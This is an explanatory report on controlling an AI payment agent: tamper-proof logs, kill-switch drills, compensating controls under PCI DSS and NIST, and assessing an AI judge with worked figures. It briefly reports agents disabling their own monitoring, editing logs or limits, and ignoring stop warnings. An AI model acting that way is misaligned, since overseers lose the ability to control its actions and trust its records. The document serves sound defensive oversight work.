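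| What the checks decided | Gate: allow, under policy version 14. Judge: pass |
| What took effect | The bank accepted the payment at 10:43 |
| What followed | The supplier complained after three weeks, and the bank recovered €600 |

The log should keep a copy of the supplier's record as the agent saw it, because someone may later correct the account number. If several agents handled the invoice, the log should also show how authority passed between them. JPMorgan Chase calls these "delegated-lineage records" and wants them to show who authorised an important action and within what scope. If an agent uses a clerk's login, its payments can't be traced this way because they look like the clerk's.

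### Keeping logs, limits and stops out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit its own controls, it can remove evidence of a mistake from its log or raise its spending cap. It may do this without intending harm, because it treats the limit as a technical obstacle to finishing a task such as Friday's payments. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

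The payment agent should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, and the log should be kept in an account the agent can't access. The component that makes payments can enforce the limits, and the bank can enforce a second, higher daily limit in case that component fails. The stop should cut off access to the bank, because an agent can ignore a message telling it to stop, as one ignored Lemkin's eleven warnings.

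The company can check for gaps in the log by comparing its payment count with the bank's. If the bank reports 1,920 small payments and the log shows 1,915, five payments took a route that nobody was recording. The circuit breaker should also use the bank's figures where possible, because otherwise it would rely on the agent's count of its own payments, which could be wrong.

### Timing the stop

The 20 minutes in the exposure calculation is a guess until someone measures it. Telukunta and colleagues propose drilling kill switches every quarter and recording how long each drill takes. They also recommend stopping agents and feeding them corrupted tool responses to see whether the other controls respond.

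The payment company could run a drill with one-cent payments to an account it owns. Suppose the test fault begins at 11:00, the alert arrives at 11:09, the manager decides to stop the agent at 11:16, someone presses the switch at 11:18 and the last payment leaves at 11:20. Letting the breaker act without waiting for the manager would save seven minutes, or €42,000 in payments at the normal rate, while a faster switch would save at most a few minutes.

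The case for frequent drills rests mainly on experience. Telukunta and colleagues report that override paths, rollbacks and circuit breakers on the platforms they helped run stayed useful only when staff exercised them, but they give no figures. They also studied 62 publicly documented agent failures and judged that 79% involved operational weaknesses, a category that includes poor monitoring and rollback. The exact percentage is unreliable because AI models did the initial classification and spectacular failures are more likely to be made public.

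The scoring system is less demanding than the advice it accompanies. A company can earn the second-highest score with annual drills, but for the highest it must track whether its drill times and detection times are improving. A company whose agent, staff or bank connection changes every few months has good reason to prefer the recommended quarterly schedule.

The company should run some drills when the usual manager is away. If the stop then takes 45 minutes, the exposure is €270,000, and the company should plan on that figure rather than the average. If its leadership has agreed to risk no more than €100,000 on a single fault, the company can lower the cap on unconfirmed payments or hold payments longer until the stop takes less time in drills.

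## Deciding whether a substitute control is good enough

A stop that works in drills limits what the payment company can lose, but the company still has to decide whether its new controls make up for the human review it dropped. The most developed written test for this comes from the payment-card industry. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets security requirements for businesses that handle card data. A business that can't meet a requirement may use a compensating control if its assessor agrees that it is sufficient.

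NIST has a shorter set of conditions for information systems. Neither body wrote its test for AI agents, and neither test binds a private company whose agent pays suppliers by bank transfer. The company can still borrow from both, because the tests depend on what a control achieves and would apply equally to a clerk or a model.

### The payment-card criteria

Under PCI DSS, only a business with a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint may use a compensating control. The control must meet six criteria:

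1. It matches the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
2. It gives a similar level of defence against the same risk.
3. It goes "above and beyond" the other requirements in the standard.
4. It doesn't rely on a requirement that already applies to the item under review, although a requirement from another area can count.
5. It addresses any extra risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement.
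6. It works now and in the future. It can't make up for a task that the business missed in the past.

If a business can't encrypt administrators' passwords as they cross its network, it can't compensate by requiring complex passwords or locking accounts after failed attempts. PCI DSS already requires both, and someone who intercepts an unencrypted password can read it however complex it is.

A combination of controls can replace a single one. For example, if a software supplier hasn't yet released a security update, a business could isolate the part of its network that contains the vulnerable system, let only the necessary devices reach that system, and monitor all traffic to it.

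The business justifies the substitute control on a worksheet with six parts: the constraint, the substitute, the objectives of the original and substitute controls, any added risk, how the business tested the substitute, and how it will maintain it. The assessor re-evaluates the control every year. Anyone who helped design or install the control can't assess it, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* explains.

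The same notice, from June 2026, distinguishes businesses that can't meet a requirement from those that choose to meet it differently. The second group must use the customized approach, which the council recommends only for organisations with strong risk management. *All About INFI*, a presentation by O'Connor and Bloomfield, two of the council's managers, rules out business convenience and poor planning as constraints. A company that could easily hire reviewers but prefers a judge therefore couldn't justify a compensating control.

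### What NIST adds

Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a companion to its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, an organisation that wants to use a compensating control should pick one from the catalogue if a suitable one exists. It should also explain why it couldn't use the baseline control and how the substitute meets the need, and assess and accept the risks of the substitute.

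NIST allows more reasons for using a substitute control than the card industry does. The baseline control may be technically infeasible, cost too much for what it achieves, or interfere with the organisation's work. But an organisation can't use this process to drop a control that a law or regulation requires.

In NIST's examples, people and procedures often make up for missing technology or staff. A small organisation that can't separate duties might audit more often or screen its employees more thoroughly. The payment company instead wants software to make up for missing people, so those examples give it little direct support.

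The two tests also differ in who decides. Under PCI DSS, an assessor validates the control, while under NIST, responsible officials approve the decision and accept the risk. Neither sets a numerical threshold for "similar" or "comparable" protection, so the payment company has to choose its own measure. The share of wrong payments stopped is a sensible one.

### Seven questions

Combining the two tests gives the company seven questions to ask about any proposed substitute.

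| Question | Main basis | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was the original control for? | PCI DSS | "It has always been in the policy." |
| Why can't the company meet it? | Both | "It slows us down." |
| Does the substitute serve the same purpose? | Both | "It makes the system safer overall." |
| Is it more than the company already had to do? | PCI DSS | "The gate checks every payment anyway." |
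| What new risk does it bring? | NIST | "None." |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | NIST | "The team that built the agent." |
| When does the acceptance expire? | Yearly review in PCI DSS; temporary use in NIST | "When we get round to replacing it." |

The order saves work. If the company can meet the original requirement after all, it has no need to measure the substitute's catch rate.

### A judge in place of approval for small payments

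Company policy requires a person to review every payment so that money doesn't go to the wrong account, go out twice or pay for something nobody ordered. The company proposes that a judge screen the 1,920 small payments a day instead, and that people review only the ones it escalates.

Its reason is cost. At two minutes each, reviewing the small payments would take eight full-time reviewers, or €400,000 a year if each costs €50,000. But without review, wrong small payments would cost €1.44 million a year before recoveries, so reviewers who stopped even a third of them would cover their own cost.

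The company can argue that human review costs too much only once it has a good judge. A judge that catches 80% of wrong small payments misses about 192 a year, worth €288,000. Eight people checking everything it passed would cost more than they could save, even if they caught every error. Under NIST's conditions, that is a good enough reason to use a substitute control, though a strict card-industry assessor might call it a preference.

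It is harder to determine whether the substitute protects as well as the human review did. If the judge escalates 80% of wrong payments and reviewers stop 60% of those, together they catch 48%. A full human review that caught half of all wrong payments would have been slightly better.

The company can raise the combined catch rate by holding each escalated payment until someone supplies the missing evidence, such as a purchase order or a record of a phone call, so that a reviewer can't release it with a click. If this stops 90% of the wrong payments that the judge escalates, the rate rises to 72%.

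| Wrong payments stopped after escalation | Combined catch rate | Wrong small payments a year | Loss before recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | About 500 | €750,000 |
| 90% | 72% | About 270 | €400,000 |

If the company's leadership will accept a loss of €500,000 a year, only the stricter design qualifies.

The new risk is that the judge may pass the same kind of forged invoice every time. The company can count its cap on unconfirmed payments as part of the substitute because it added the cap to limit losses from this risk. It can't count the supplier-list gate because its policy already required that gate.

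The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, guidance for payment systems, advise against letting AI give management-level approval, because it can't take responsibility. AI may still inform a person's decision and act on it afterwards. In the council's example, a responsible person might authorise software patches all together or one system at a time, depending on the risk.

A finance manager could similarly give standing approval for small payments to established accounts, within a daily limit. The judge could withhold approval from a suspicious payment but could not approve one outside the manager's limits.

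On those terms, the company should accept the judge for small payments once people have reviewed a sample to check that a full review would not have caught much more than 72%. The finance director, who answers for the losses, should accept the remaining risk for an initial six months. The company should decide again after that, or sooner if the model, its instructions or the types of invoice change.

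### A judge in place of approval for new bank details

The company also proposes to let the judge approve changes to suppliers' bank details. The original control is meant to confirm that the supplier made the request, because every later payment will go to the new account.

This proposal fails at the second question because the company can afford to have a person review each request. Suppose it receives five requests a week, and each review takes 15 minutes, including a phone call to the number in the original contract. That is about 63 hours a year, or roughly €1,600 of a reviewer's time. One successful fraud could divert €30,000 in a month, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one such fraud every 19 years.

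The judge is a poor substitute for the phone call. It can compare the request with the company's records and notice odd wording, but a fraudster who controls the supplier's email account can make the request pass both checks. The phone call brings in outside information that even a more capable judge would lack if it read only the same documents.

The company already required a person to approve any payment to an account that had changed in the past 30 days, so it can't count that rule as compensation for removing a different one. The person reviewing the payment might also miss a bad change, because the account number would match the supplier list once the judge had approved the change.

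The company should therefore reject the proposal and keep the person. It can still use the judge to hold suspicious requests, since a wrongly delayed change does much less harm than a wrongly approved one. The PCI Security Standards Council makes a similar exception for AI that isolates systems in response to an attack without prior approval, but warns that attackers may try to exploit this to cause disruption.

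I would judge a check differently if it brought in equally independent evidence. If the bank could reliably confirm that the new account belonged to the supplier, software could do part of what the phone call does now.

### Extra testing in place of a supplier's information

The company that supplies the agent's model won't disclose how it trained the model, how the model performs on financial documents, when it changes the model or what it does with customers' data. The payment company's third proposal is to run more tests of its own.

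The Global Financial Markets Association told the Financial Stability Board that financial firms can't always get the information they need from suppliers, and may lack the bargaining power to obtain compensating terms in a contract. A company that pays a few hundred invoices an hour has even less bargaining power than a large bank.

Whether testing serves the same purpose depends on what the supplier is withholding.

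| Missing information | Why the company wants it | Can testing replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on invoices | To estimate how often the agent will be wrong | Yes. Tests on the company's own types of invoice are better evidence |
| Training data and known weaknesses | To predict which unusual cases will cause errors | Partly. A test reveals only the weaknesses it happens to trigger |
| Notice of changes to the model | To know when earlier test results no longer apply | Partly. Repeated tests may detect a change after it has taken effect |
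| Use of customers' data | To protect suppliers' prices and bank details | No. The agent's payments reveal nothing about it |

Tests can easily miss rare weaknesses. Suppose the model misreads an invoice format used for one payment in 5,000. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices has only about an 18% chance of including that format, but an agent that processes 500,000 invoices a year would receive it about 100 times.

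In an example from the FSB draft, a retail lender wanted to use a machine-learning model whose workings it couldn't fully assess. To compensate, it set higher standards for the model's performance, planned frequent monitoring, and ran the model alongside its older one to compare the results. Its compliance experts also examined the input data and removed some features correlated with characteristics the lender wasn't allowed to use. That last step required access to the data, which a company buying a closed model may not have.

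Testing can also expose the information that the company wants to protect. This happens if the company sends thousands of real invoices to a supplier that won't explain how it uses data. The company should use invented or redacted invoices until the supplier explains this.

The company should accept extra testing in place of the supplier's performance figures and, for small payments only, in place of details about training. It should repeat the tests regularly and let the acceptance expire when the contract comes up for renewal. It should not accept testing in place of a commitment on data use, and it also needs either notice of changes to the model or a fixed version of it. If the supplier refuses these terms, the agent is no safer to use just because the company lacked the bargaining power to get them.

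### When compensation ends or fails

The FSB draft says compensating controls are often temporary. That fits the supplier's missing information, because the supplier may disclose more or the company may find another supplier. It fits the small payments less well, because the company will probably never have enough people to read 1,920 of them a day. After a year of good results, rewriting the policy to make the judge the primary control for small payments would be more honest than continuing to renew an exception.

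An acceptance's expiry date has no effect unless something changes when it passes. The company should start its review two months before that date and, if the results are poor, reduce the agent's share of payments in stages. If the gate sent every small payment to a person as soon as the acceptance lapsed, 1,920 extra reviews would arrive on the first morning, and a manager would probably renew the acceptance without reading the evidence.

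Accepting the judge as a substitute control doesn't cover payments made before it was installed either. If the company dropped human review three months before it installed the judge, about 240 wrong small payments may have gone out in between. Under the sixth PCI DSS criterion, the judge can't compensate for those, so someone has to look for them.

If compensating controls can't bring the risk of a hard-to-explain system within a firm's risk appetite, the FSB draft advises the firm to consider a more explainable system or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior". If the problem is a supplier's lack of transparency, the firm may decide not to use the product.

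For the payment company, the alternative might be ordinary invoice-matching software. If the software matched 70% of invoices, people would handle the other 600 a day, which would take 20 hours of work. This would be slower and more expensive than using an agent that handles nearly everything. The software is still the better choice if the agent would lose €750,000 a year and leadership has set a limit of €500,000.

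### Do several weak controls make a strong one?

The main argument for accepting imperfect substitutes is that they work in layers. If a gate, a judge and a reviewer each miss 20% of wrong payments, and they miss them for unrelated reasons, only 0.8% will get past all three, or eight of the 1,000 wrong payments a year.

Both bodies support some version of this argument. NIST notes that an organisation usually needs a set of controls that reinforce one another, and that the failure of one may not matter if the set still works as a whole. The FSB draft recommends several layers of cyber defence, so that the others still work if an attacker gets through one.

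But suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong payments result from false entries in the supplier list, and all three controls rely on that list. Each control could still catch 80% of wrong payments, yet at least 100 a year would get through instead of eight. A fourth control that used the same list wouldn't catch those 100 either. As with two similar judges, the combined protection depends on how often the controls miss the same cases.

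The company can look for such weaknesses by listing causes of wrong payments and checking each control against them.

| Cause | Gate | Judge | Reviewer | A control that fails for a different reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False account number in the supplier list | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it without a phone call | A call to the number in the original contract |
| Invoice for goods nobody ordered | Misses it unless the rules require an order | May catch it | May catch it | Confirmation from the department that supposedly placed the order |
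| Fault in the software that sends payments | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Comparison with the bank's report, using a separate supplier list |

For two of the causes in the table, the company has almost no protection until it adds something that uses different information. Counting layers would not reveal this, because every row has three. NIST similarly suggests tracing whether the failure of one control led to the failure of others.

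### If the human control was weak to begin with

Supporters of AI review can fairly answer much of this criticism by comparing an AI judge with actual human reviewers, who often miss errors, as the tests of human approval found. GFMA argues that for lower-risk uses, automated monitoring may work better than manual reviews that add no value. It also asks the FSB to clarify that replacing an existing process with AI doesn't automatically increase risk.

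The reply is right to compare the new controls with the review they replace. If the company's reviewers would have caught 40% of wrong small payments, a combined catch rate of 72% is a large improvement, even if the judge and the agent share some blind spots. Insisting on the old review would cost the company money without protecting anyone.

A substitute can be better than a weak control and still not be good enough. If beating the existing control were sufficient, a company whose reviewers had stopped paying attention and caught only 10% could replace them with a judge that caught 15%. PCI DSS avoids this by comparing the substitute with the intent and rigour of the original requirement, however badly the business was meeting it. The payment company should check both that the substitute catches more than its reviewers actually caught and that the remaining loss is within its limit.

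A person who performs poorly on average may still do some tasks well. A reviewer who skims hundreds of routine invoices may still properly make five phone calls a week to verify changes to bank details. Fixing this human control, by requiring the call and recording the result, is cheaper than replacing it.

The reply also counts against any judge that depends on people to handle its alarms, because the same weak reviewers can release the payments it stops. A company that doesn't trust its reviewers should let the judge's refusals stand until someone produces new evidence.

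## Testing the controls and reporting the result

The payment company's case for its judge depends on figures that someone has to measure, such as the 72% of wrong small payments that the judge and the reviewers together should stop. An assessor has to test the design of each control, to establish whether it would serve its purpose if everything worked as intended. The assessor also has to test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it did work over a period with the company's real staff and software.

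The phone call that confirms a supplier's new bank details is well designed, but if the records show that staff made it for only 56 of the last 60 changes, the control failed four times. Conversely, a gate that checks only an invoice's format and amount may run perfectly for a year without stopping any transfers to the wrong account, and a second year of perfect records would not show that it can stop them.

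### The assessment in order

In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops a private assurance standard for AI agents, asked the FSB to adopt this distinction. It also argued that assessing the underlying model can't establish whether a deployment has adequate controls. Assessing the payment agent takes eight steps.

1. **Fix the scope and version.** The assessor records the model, prompt, tools, permissions, spending limits and approval points, and the version of the criteria used to judge them. AIUC calls the conditions within which an agent may work its "operating envelope".
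2. **Map each requirement to a control.** A requirement with no control beside it is already a finding.
3. **Inspect the design.** The assessor reads the gate's rules and the judge's criteria as they stand in the live system, and follows one payment from invoice to bank statement.
4. **Test the controls,** including under conditions that rarely arise in normal work.
5. **Examine live records.** These show whether each control ran every time, and which errors really occur.
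6. **Rate the gaps.** A gap is serious if it could take losses past the limit that leadership set or if a required control is missing. It is moderate if another tested control covers it, and minor if it only slows an investigation.
7. **Report** the evidence, its limitations, the residual risk, any conditions and the name of the person who decides.
8. **Set the triggers for reassessment.** AIUC's list includes changes to the model, prompt, tools, permissions, approval thresholds, scale of use and human oversight, as well as incidents and near misses.

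AIUC prefers targeted reassessment where the company can show which parts a change leaves untouched. If the company changes only its log storage, for example, it can repeat the reconstruction test without retesting the judge. A new judge model affects the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the reviewers' workload, so the company needs to measure all three again.

The people who run the agent can gather much of the evidence, but they shouldn't assess it. Under AIUC's proposal, the agent's owner presents the case, a separate risk function challenges it, and internal audit then checks the design and operation of the controls. The company brings in an outside assessor when it lacks the skill, independence or access to do this itself. A small company without an internal audit team can still ask someone outside the project to choose the samples and count the results.

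### What each test checks

| Test | What the assessor checks | A result that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong payments | The share that would have left the company's account, for each type of error | A good average that hides one weak type |
| Attempts to act without passing the gate | Whether any route to the bank works without the gate's approval | Success on the routes in the system diagram, with no search for others |
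| Loss of the judge or an approver | Whether payments wait, and whether anyone learns why | A safe response to a full shutdown, when a late or garbled answer would count as a pass |
| Timed stop | Minutes from the start of the fault to the last payment | A drill at a convenient hour with the usual manager present |
| Restore from backup | Whether the ledger agrees with the bank before the agent restarts | A restored file that nobody has compared with the bank's records |
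| Reconstruction of sampled payments | Whether an outsider can establish who authorised the payment, what the agent read and which checks ran | A full log that holds only the agent's own account of its work |

The company can run the more disruptive tests on a copy of the system, but should then confirm that the live system has the same settings.

A test is more informative if the assessor repeats it with one condition changed. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, describes a finance agent that receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000. Company policy requires an extra approval for payments above $50,000, and none is on record, so the system should prepare the payment but hold it. The assessor then adds the approval and submits the same request, which should now go through. If the system holds it again, the first result showed only that the system blocks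 large payments, not that it checks for the approval.

Sure also recommends introducing faults into the information the agent depends on, such as an outdated document or a false entry in its memory. In the test copy, the payment company could give its agent last year's supplier list and see which control, if any, detects the problem.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company plants 300 wrong payments and its controls stop every one. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because a control that misses one error in 500 would usually pass this test. If the true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

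m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, m is 0.99%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of m.

When a control misses some of the errors, the assessor needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the share caught (p), the number of trials (n) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

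[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a judge that catches 40 of 50 planted errors, this gives about 67% to 89%.

| Result | What it supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No misses in 30 trials | Miss rate below about 10% |
| No misses in 60 | Miss rate below about 5% |
| No misses in 300 | Miss rate below about 1% |
| No misses in 3,000 | Miss rate below about 0.1% |
| 40 of 50 caught | Catch rate of about 67% to 89% |
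| 160 of 200 caught | Catch rate of about 74% to 85% |

Running four times as many trials roughly halves the width of the range. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the decision. The company's leadership will accept losses of up to €500,000 a year on small payments. If the people who handle the judge's alarms stop 90% of the wrong payments it escalates, a catch rate between 67% and 89% means annual losses between about €570,000 and €290,000. The limit falls inside that range, so 50 trials can't show whether losses would stay within it.

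A larger test could. Suppose the company plants 300 wrong small payments just before the judge, and 216 of them (72%) never reach the point where money would leave. The range for the share stopped by the whole chain is then about 67% to 77%, which implies losses of €330,000 to €480,000 a year. At ten planted payments a day, the test takes six weeks. If the judge escalates eight of the ten, reviewers spend an extra half-hour a day on them.

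During the test, reviewers would see about 11 wrong payments a day instead of three. That may keep them more alert than usual, so the measured rate may be slightly too high.

Sampling ordinary payments is no substitute for testing the controls. Even without controls, only 0.2% of the agent's payments are wrong, so a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no errors. A clean sample of that size would rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 1%, which is five times the rate without controls.

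### Why the rates do not carry over

These calculations are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the errors the company will face. Testing 300 copies of one forged invoice with different dates provides little more evidence than testing one copy.

The mix of errors also matters. Suppose the 300 planted payments are of three types, with 100 of each, and the results are as follows.

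| Planted error | Stopped |
|---|---|
| Invoice for goods nobody ordered | 92 of 100 |
| Price above the one in the contract | 90 of 100 |
| False account number already in the supplier list | 34 of 100 |

The overall rate of 72% holds only if the three types of error are equally common in practice. If half of the errors involved false account numbers, the rate would be 62.5% and the company would lose €540,000 a year, which is over its limit. A fraudster who learned about the weakness could make that share much larger.

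A measured rate can shift even further when the test conditions change. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates its method for grading AI audits with published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The benchmark gave the model people's email addresses and measured how often it revealed them. It revealed none when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. The average, 45%, describes none of these situations, so the taxonomy bases the grade on the worst result and also records whether the problem is isolated or widespread.

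A small change in input took that model from no failures to failing most of the time, and no confidence interval around the first result would have predicted this. The model is old, and the figures come from a benchmark rather than a working deployment, but a payment company that plants only clumsy forgeries could make the same mistake.

The old interval does not apply to a changed model, because the trials sampled the behaviour of a different system. The new model may well be better on average and still miss a type of invoice that the old one caught. The company can run its 300 saved cases through the new judge in an afternoon, but it should also add new cases. If developers have adjusted the judge's instructions until it passes the saved cases, its score on them no longer predicts much about how it will do on others.

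### Four published methods

The four methods below help with different parts of an assessment, and none supplies a catch rate that the payment company could use.

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, by Khoo and colleagues, is most helpful with the second step, mapping requirements to controls. It links each capability to specific risks and each risk to recommended controls. For business transactions, the risks include unauthorised payments and leaked credentials. The controls have three levels: mandatory, standard but adaptable, and best practice for high-risk systems.

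A company scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and must treat the risks that reach its thresholds on both. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a fictional research agent. Ten reach the thresholds, and these have 17 associated controls. The thresholds keep the work manageable, but they can exclude rare disasters. The company in the example requires a likelihood of at least four, so it would set aside a risk with the maximum impact and a likelihood of three. The payment company should treat any risk with a high enough impact, whatever its likelihood. Otherwise, its assessment could leave out a rare but very expensive fraud.

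FINOS's *Governance as Code* addresses another weakness, which is that design inspections go out of date. It has firms describe their system's architecture in a machine-readable form, so that software can check each new version against the required controls before release. The running process also enforces human sign-off, and logs from each step let the firm reconstruct a decision. If a developer removed the approval step for large payments, this kind of check could stop the release that day, whereas an annual audit might not find the change for months. The check can confirm that an approval step exists, but not that the approver reads the invoice.

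CAGE-1 is more useful for the tests themselves. It scores an agent on 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and failure behaviour, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored, evidenced and replayable). High-risk dimensions should reach level 3 or 4 before the agent goes live. Under the framework, each controlled action should also have a receipt that records who had authority, which condition passed or failed and what the system did.

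These levels measure how thoroughly a company has built and documented a control, not how many errors the control catches. A judge that ran on every payment, kept excellent records and missed 70% of errors could still score well. The company would therefore need to set a minimum catch rate alongside each score.

AIUC's evidence package is the best template for the report. For each risk, it records the control's objective, evidence that the control exists, a test with a stated pass mark, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the decision. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence includes the tool settings, transaction limits and call records, followed by an independent test of actions outside the agent's authority. AIUC leaves the decision to the institution and treats a supplier's certificate as an input to that decision.

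AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. Under its scheme, accredited auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence", a risk that would apply to its own standard if many firms adopted it. The response is one of many listed in the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026), and its listing does not mean the FSB endorses it.

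| Method | What it measures | Validation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (Khoo and colleagues) | Which risks apply and whether the matching controls are in place | Two invented worked examples; no empirical evaluation by December 2025 |
| Governance as Code (FINOS) | Whether each build contains the required controls, and what the running system did | A working demonstration with loan approvals |
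| CAGE-1 (Sure) | How far the company enforces, records and can replay its controls | Illustrative cases; a proposed trial on three to five agents |
| Evidence package (AIUC) | Whether a named deployment's controls are well designed and work in practice | A hypothetical refund case; AIUC submitted no real one |

Sure's payment example scores tool safety at 1 without the framework's controls and 4 with them, but Sure presents the case as a scenario, so the improvement is only an illustration. The FINOS demonstration is stronger evidence that a firm can build the system, but it doesn't show that using it leads to fewer bad decisions. To show that any of these methods works, someone would have to use it to assess a group of agents, then check whether the agents that did well caused fewer losses than the others.

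The payment company can measure the catch rates itself without waiting for that research. It can take its list of risks from Khoo and colleagues, its build checks from FINOS, its repeated tests from Sure and its report format from AIUC.

### The completed assessment

Suppose the agent has run for 12 weeks (60 working days) under the finance director's temporary acceptance. An assessor from outside the project reports the following results, all invented for this example.

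| Requirement | Control | Evidence | Result | Gap | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment avoids the gate | Only the paying component holds bank credentials | Attempts by 25 other routes; 12 weeks of the bank's payment counts | One old access key worked; all counts matched the log | Serious | Head of IT | Same day |
| Wrong small payments cost no more than €500,000 a year | Judge; stopped payments wait for new evidence | 300 planted errors | 216 stopped; estimated loss €330,000 to €480,000 | Serious: only 34 of 100 false account numbers stopped | Finance director | 30 days |
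| A phone call confirms every change of bank details | Reviewer calls the number in the original contract | All 60 changes in 12 weeks | 56 calls on record | Serious: four accounts unconfirmed | Head of accounts payable | Two days for the four; 30 days for the past year's changes |
| A person approves every payment above €10,000 | Two trained reviewers | 60 planted errors; approval log | 54 stopped (range 80% to 95%) | Moderate: one reviewer worked alone on five days | Head of accounts payable | 60 days |
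| One fault costs no more than €100,000 | €90,000 cap on unconfirmed payments; manual stop | Cap test on a copy; three stop drills | Cap held; stops took 18, 20 and 45 minutes | Moderate: the slowest stop alone would allow €270,000 | Head of operations | 60 days |
| Payments wait if the judge or approver is unavailable | Gate fails closed | Judge disconnected for 30 minutes; late and garbled answers; absent approver | All 120 small payments waited; no unanswered request went through | None | Head of IT | Retest in six months |
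| Staff can restore the ledger without paying twice | Backup and the bank's report | Restore of a copy two hours old | Staff re-entered all 480 missing payments before the restart | None | Head of IT | Retest in six months |
| An outsider can reconstruct any payment | Log that the agent can't edit | 60 payments chosen at random | 57 complete; three lacked the supplier record the agent saw | Minor | Head of IT | 60 days |
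| The model doesn't change without notice | Fixed version under the supplier's contract | Contract; version numbers in the log | Same version throughout | None | Head of purchasing | Two months before the contract ends |

The assessor recommends that the company restrict the agent, and the finance director makes the decision.

The estimated loss is within the limit, but that isn't enough for the company to approve the agent, because the second and third rows describe two controls that fail against the same fraud. Staff missed the confirming call for four of 60 changes. At that rate, they would miss it for about 17 of the 250 changes in a year. Once a false account number is in the supplier list, the later checks on small payments stop the fraud only about a third of the time.

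Refusing would be excessive on this evidence. The cap held, so one fault should stay within €100,000, and the bank's payment counts show no sign that anyone used the old key to send an unrecorded payment. Taking the agent out of service would mean people again handling 1,920 small payments a day, which is 64 hours of work, to fix a weakness that affects a small and identifiable group of accounts.

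The agent therefore stops until the head of IT has withdrawn the old key and the assessor has confirmed that it no longer works. It may then resume paying invoices of up to €10,000, but the gate holds any payment to an account that changed in the past year unless a confirming call is on record. Calling the suppliers behind all 250 changes would take about 63 hours. The company also changes its software so that nobody can save a new account number without recording the call.

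The finance director can lift the restriction once staff have checked the old changes and confirmed with the suppliers that a genuine call was made for each of the next 60 new ones. Sixty changes without a missed call would put the upper bound on the rate of missed calls near 5%. At five changes a week, that takes another 12 weeks, and by then the original six-month acceptance will be about to expire. If the agent's model, the judge's instructions or either one's permissions change before then, the affected tests start again.
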